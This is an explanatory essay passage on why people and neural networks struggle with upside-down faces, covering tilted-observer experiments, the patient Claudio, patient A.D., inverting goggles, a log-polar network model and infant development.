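A face's orientation relative to the room had between a fifth and a third as much effect as its orientation relative to the viewer's eyes. The room's effect remained when Davidenko and Flusberg tested 26 new volunteers and adjusted the headrest for each one to compensate for eye roll. People's eyes roll slightly in their sockets when they tilt their heads, by a measured average of four degrees, which could have explained the effect by bringing faces that were upright in the room closer to upright in the eye.

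Davidenko and Flusberg left several cues in place, including the screen, the walls and gravity, so their experiment doesn't show which of them mattered. Chang, Harris and Troje had tried to separate the cues in 2010 with a room that could rotate around the observer. They found no reliable effect of the room or of gravity on faces, although their results tended in the same direction as Davidenko and Flusberg's. With 24 combinations of body, room and picture, they may have had too little data for each to detect a small effect. Davidenko and Flusberg mention a study in weightlessness, in which the usual inversion effect was about as large as on Earth.

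Lobmaier and Mast tested more extreme positions. They strapped 13 people into a motorised chair, held their heads still, and turned them to five angles between upright and upside down. At each angle, the volunteers saw faces for a fifth of a second and judged whether each face was normal or Thatcherised. As the face turned away from upright relative to the eyes, sensitivity (d′) fell gradually from 5.36 to 1.53.

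Turning participants clearly affected their performance only at 135 degrees, where they did worse. Lobmaier and Mast attribute this to gravity, but performance at that angle was lower in general, and the gap between upright and inverted faces did not change significantly. Oddly, participants did better completely upside down than at 135 degrees, though that difference was not significant either.

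Tests on networks treat inversion as a change to the image alone, which is a reasonable approximation for faces but a worse one for movement. *Local invariants for biological motion perception* (Chang, 2010) used films that show only a few points on a walking body, as moving dots. People's sensitivity to these figures depended mainly on orientation relative to the observer, as it does for faces, but the felt direction of gravity also contributed.

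One reason may be that gravity shapes movement. Chang traced part of the inversion effect for walking figures to the vertical acceleration of the feet. In another study, *The Effect of Object and Event Orientation on Perception of Biological Motion*, people watched a dot figure of a man walking on his hands. They detected him more easily when the film was upright than when it was inverted. Inverting it put his body the usual way up but made his movement inconsistent with gravity. A video network could learn from the dots alone how gravity shapes movement, but it would lack the inner-ear signal that a tilted viewer uses to judge which way things should fall.

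### Claudio

People mostly see faces the same way up as their own, so it is hard to tell whether they are good with upright faces because of practice or because they were born with a preference for faces that match their own orientation. Duchaine, Rezlescu and colleagues (2023), in *The development of upright face perception depends on evolved orientation-specific mechanisms*, studied Claudio, a man in Brazil who was born with a condition that fixes many of his joints in place. His head is bent back almost 180 degrees, so his face is upside down relative to most of the faces he sees.

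Claudio usually kneels when he talks to people or watches television, so the faces he sees are upside down relative to his eyes. His mother said she also held him in that orientation when he was a baby. Duchaine and colleagues call a face upright if its eyes are above its mouth, regardless of the viewer's orientation, so Claudio sees the faces they call upright as upside down.

If only experience mattered, Claudio should do better with upright faces, because he has seen many more of them. If only an inborn preference for his own orientation mattered, he should do better with inverted ones. Similar scores would suggest that both contribute.

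The researchers tested Claudio at home in 2015 and, more thoroughly, in 2019, when he was 42. The 2019 tests included seven tasks of detecting a face in black-and-white patterns and seven of matching pictures of the same person from different angles. In another task, which he did twice, he had to find the Thatcherised face among three. The researchers had chosen tasks with large inversion effects in other people. Twenty-two people of about his age did the same tasks online as controls. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers.

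| Task | Controls, upright | Controls, inverted | Claudio, upright | Claudio, inverted | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting a face | 89.5 | 57.6 | 74.7 | 74.3 | 43 |
| Matching identity | 82.5 | 63.6 | 61.0 | 67.5 | 36 |
| Finding the Thatcherised face | 95.8 | 51.0 | 91.5 | 75.0 | 33 |

Claudio detected faces and matched identities about equally well whether the faces were upright or inverted, and the 2015 results were similar. He did better with upright faces only when he had to find the Thatcherised one. Duchaine and colleagues conclude that evolved mechanisms and experience both contribute to detecting and matching faces, and that experience plays a larger part in noticing Thatcherised features.

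The conclusion about Thatcherised faces is less certain because it rests on a single kind of task, and Claudio's advantage with upright faces in that task was not significantly smaller than the controls' (16.5 points against 44.8). Compared with the controls, his inversion effect differed significantly between the Thatcher task and detection, but not between the Thatcher task and identity matching.

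Claudio's experience clearly helped him detect faces. He detected upright faces, which he sees upside down, better than any of the controls detected inverted ones, and the same was true of finding Thatcherised faces. But four decades of seeing people this way had given him no measurable advantage in telling them apart. He was no better at matching upright faces (61.0%) than the controls were at matching inverted ones (63.6%).

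Claudio may simply be poor at recognising faces in either orientation. He scored 46% on a standard memory test for upright faces, on which people in the United States average 84%. He also named 19 of 56 famous people, compared with 26 for his sister and 36 for a neighbour. Duchaine and colleagues acknowledge that an inborn face system might have deteriorated in infancy because he saw too few suitable faces. He might then recognise faces by some other means, in which case his results would provide little evidence about how the ability develops in other people.

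We also don't know how many upright and how many inverted faces he has seen. If he had seen equal numbers, experience alone could explain his equal scores. Duchaine and colleagues reply that equal experience would not explain why he did better with upright faces in the Thatcher task.

A network with experience similar to Claudio's, like those Dobs and colleagues trained only on inverted faces, should do clearly better in all three kinds of task at the orientation it has seen most. Claudio did so in only one. Either people start with something these networks lack, or Claudio's ability to recognise faces developed in an unusual way.

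### Patient A.D.

Another unusual case suggests that the brain may turn inverted faces upright. Dartmouth College's *To Perceive Faces, Your Brain Relies on a Process* (2020) describes A.D., a man in his early sixties with damage to a bundle of fibres connecting the visual areas of the brain's two halves. The right side of people's faces looked melted to him, while the left side looked normal.

A.D. saw distortions in 17 of 20 photographs of faces but in none of the photographs of objects, houses and cars. Two of the three faces that looked normal were in profile, with the affected side out of view. The researchers then showed him 15 faces in various positions, including upside down. When a face was upside down, the distortion moved with the features to the left of the picture. It would have stayed on the right if the damage had affected one side of his field of view. Across the rotations,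 all but two of the distortions he reported affected the side of the face that had looked melted when upright.

The researchers concluded that the brain adjusts the size, viewpoint and orientation of every face to match a stored template, much as face-recognition software does. Such software typically finds the eyes, turns the face upright and crops it before the network receives it. An experimenter who inverts the faces after this step tests only part of the system, and the whole system might recognize inverted faces much better.

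If the brain turns inverted faces upright, it is puzzling that people find them so hard to recognise. The process may be slow, or it may match each feature to the right place in the template without preserving the exact distances between features. A.D.'s reports can't settle this, because he described how the faces looked, not whose they were. He is also a single patient, whose brain damage may have changed how he processes faces.

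### Inverting goggles

The lens of the eye projects an upside-down image onto the retina, yet people see the world the right way up. In the 1890s, the psychologist George Stratton wondered whether they would still do so if the image on the retina were upright. He covered one eye and wore a tube of lenses over the other, which rotated his view by 180 degrees. In his longer experiment, he wore it for eight days. At first he reached in the wrong direction, but by the end he could move around without much thought. It is harder to establish how things looked to him. He wrote that they sometimes seemed upright, depending partly on where he felt his own body to be.

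From the 1930s, Theodor Erismann and Ivo Kohler ran longer experiments in Innsbruck. Their goggles used a mirror to flip the view top to bottom without swapping left and right, which is a reflection rather than an inversion in the sense used here. People wearing such goggles learned to ride bicycles and ski. Some reported that things had begun to look upright, sometimes one object at a time. For example, a candle might look upside down until someone lit it.

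Reports like this are ambiguous. A person who says that a room looks normal again may see it the right way up, or may have stopped noticing that it is upside down. Being able to pour tea doesn't distinguish the two, because pouring only requires moving the hand in the right direction.

Linden and colleagues used a better test in 1999, with four people who wore inverting goggles for six to ten days. People tend to assume that light comes from above, so a disc that is bright at the top and dark at the bottom looks like a bump, and one that is bright at the bottom looks like a dent. Goggles that turn the view upside down should therefore make bumps look like dents. If the wearers had come to see the world upright again, the bumps should have looked like bumps again.

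The volunteers quickly regained their skill in moving and handling things, but shading still looked inverted to them, and none reported that the world had turned upright. Brain scans also showed no change in how the early visual areas laid out the image. A study of four people over ten days can't rule out a slower change, but the results suggest that the earlier volunteers had mostly learned to act on an upside-down view.

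A network can adapt in a similar way. If researchers retrain only its last layer on inverted pictures, its answers may improve while its embeddings stay the same. Researchers would have to examine the embeddings as well as the score to find out what had changed, as Linden and colleagues examined shading as well as skill.

### From the eye to the cortex

*The face inversion effect and the anatomical mapping from the visual field*, by Cottrell's group, sets out the idea, mentioned earlier, that people struggle with inverted faces partly because of the bent map of the image in V1. The map represents a point roughly by its distance r from where the person is looking and its angle θ around that spot:

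(r, θ) → (log r, θ).

Turning the image by an angle φ adds φ to every θ, which slides everything up or down. Enlarging the image by a factor of s adds log s to every log r, which slides everything sideways.

To see how the map's edges affect an inverted face, suppose the map runs from −90 to 270 degrees, both of which point straight down. When a person looks at the middle of an upright face, one eye is at 45 degrees, the other at 135 and the mouth at 260.

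| Face | Order on the map |
|---|---|
| Upright | right-hand eye (45°), left-hand eye (135°), mouth (260°) |
| Tilted by 5 degrees | right-hand eye (50°), left-hand eye (140°), mouth (265°) |
| Inverted | left-hand eye (−45°), mouth (80°), right-hand eye (225°) |

Each eye is named for its place in the upright picture. A small tilt keeps the features in the same order. Inversion puts the mouth between the eyes, although each feature still looks the same on the map. The new arrangement should matter a great deal for telling people apart, but much less for telling a face from a chair.

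Cottrell tested the idea with LPNet, a standard image network that receives pictures bent in this way, sharp in the middle and blurred towards the edges. It first learned to recognise four people, and the researchers doubled the number at regular intervals up to 128, to imitate a child meeting more and more people. As the network learned, inverting the pictures impaired its recognition more.

A standard network trained on the same pictures also showed a growing inversion effect for faces, a smaller one for everyday objects and a large one for breeds of dog. The bent map only reduced the effect for faces. It may therefore help to explain why people aren't even worse at recognizing inverted faces, but a network doesn't need it to have an inversion effect. The comparison with people is also loose, because the published accounts don't describe people taking the same test as the network. The dog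 test only roughly matches Diamond and Carey's test of experts, because the network learned breeds while the experts had to remember individual dogs.

Cottrell's group also uses the mapping to explain the Thatcher illusion, but the geometry seems to count against this. Rotating a picture shifts its features along the map only if the picture rotates around the point where the person is looking. When someone looks at the middle of a face, an eye turned upside down in its socket does not shift in this way, because its upper lid, which was further from the centre of the face than the lower one, is now nearer. The same change occurs whether the face is upright or upside down, so the altered eye should look equally odd on the map in both cases.

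Claudio's results are also a problem for the mapping as a complete explanation. Most of the faces he has seen were upside down relative to his eyes, so that orientation should be the familiar one on his map. He should have been worse at matching faces in the opposite orientation, but he wasn't. V1 is also more complicated than the model because each half of the brain covers only half of the visual field.

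### What infants see

Duchaine and colleagues note that infants look at faces a great deal, and that most of those faces match the orientation of their own. The faces need not be upright relative to gravity. When a parent leans over a cot, the baby's face points at the ceiling and the parent's at the floor, but the two are aligned with each other. Such early experience would favour the eye as a reference frame, which fits the results from tilted adults.

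Guy and colleagues' training differed from childhood in using still pictures and supplied names. Their networks also lacked the signals that come with an infant's own movements. When an infant's head tilts, the image turns and the inner ear signals the movement. A network that receives a tilted copy of a photograph has no signal to indicate whether the face or the camera moved.

LPNet's growing list of people imitates one part of development, but perhaps not the most important, since babies spend their first year seeing the same few people over and over.

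Infants also differ from these networks before they have had much experience. Newborns prefer upright faces, and Duchaine and colleagues cite evidence that the electrical activity in newborns' brains differs when they see upright and inverted faces. They also cite people blind from birth whose brains respond selectively to faces they touch. Researchers could give a network a preference for face-like patterns, or train it to detect such patterns first, but they would have to choose which preference to build in, and newborns' behaviour only partly reveals their own.

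### Narrowing the gap

A network's lack of experience with inverted faces is the easiest of these differences to fix. Augmenting its training data with faces at every angle would probably remove most of its inversion effect. But people still show this effect after practice. Duchaine and colleagues mention three studies in which training adults on inverted faces had little or no effect, and one in which 16 hours of training reduced the inversion effect. A heavily augmented network might therefore be more useful than an ordinary one but less like a person. It would also still have no information about how its camera was tilted.

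Repeated processing would address another advantage people have, which is that they can take extra time over an object in an unusual pose. It seems less promising as an explanation of face perception. Claudio's controls had four seconds to look at each set of faces in the Thatcher task, but found the altered one only 51% of the time when the faces were inverted. More steps might help a network if it used them to line up the face with a template, as A.D.'s brain seems to do, but passing the same picture through the same layers again would not guarantee that.

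A robot could have the sense of gravity that an image network lacks. An accelerometer in its camera would measure a_x along the picture's width and a_y along its height. When the camera is still and roughly level, its tilt is

φ = arctan2(a_x, a_y).

A reading of (0, 9.8) means that the camera is upright, and a reading of (0, −9.8) means that it is upside down. The robot could then turn each picture upright before trying to recognise anything. It would not need to notice from the picture that something was wrong, which the weaker vision-language models failed to do. The sensor would not help with a chair that had fallen over in front of a level camera.

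Such a robot would also differ from people. If it bent over and looked between its legs at a standing person, its software would turn the face upright, and the face would be as easy to recognise as before. When Köhler looked at faces this way, they looked strange to him. A sense of gravity makes a perceiver more like a person only if the perceiver uses it as people do, and people seem to use it very little for faces.

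A body would matter more for learning to act. Engineers could mount a robot's camera upside down, switch off any automatic correction, and let the robot practise until it could pick things up again. They could then test its vision with inverted faces and shaded discs that it had not practised with. If only its movements had improved, it would resemble Linden and colleagues' volunteers, whose movements adapted during ten days in goggles but whose perception of shading apparently did not. If it had also become better at recognising inverted faces, learning to act would have changed its vision too.
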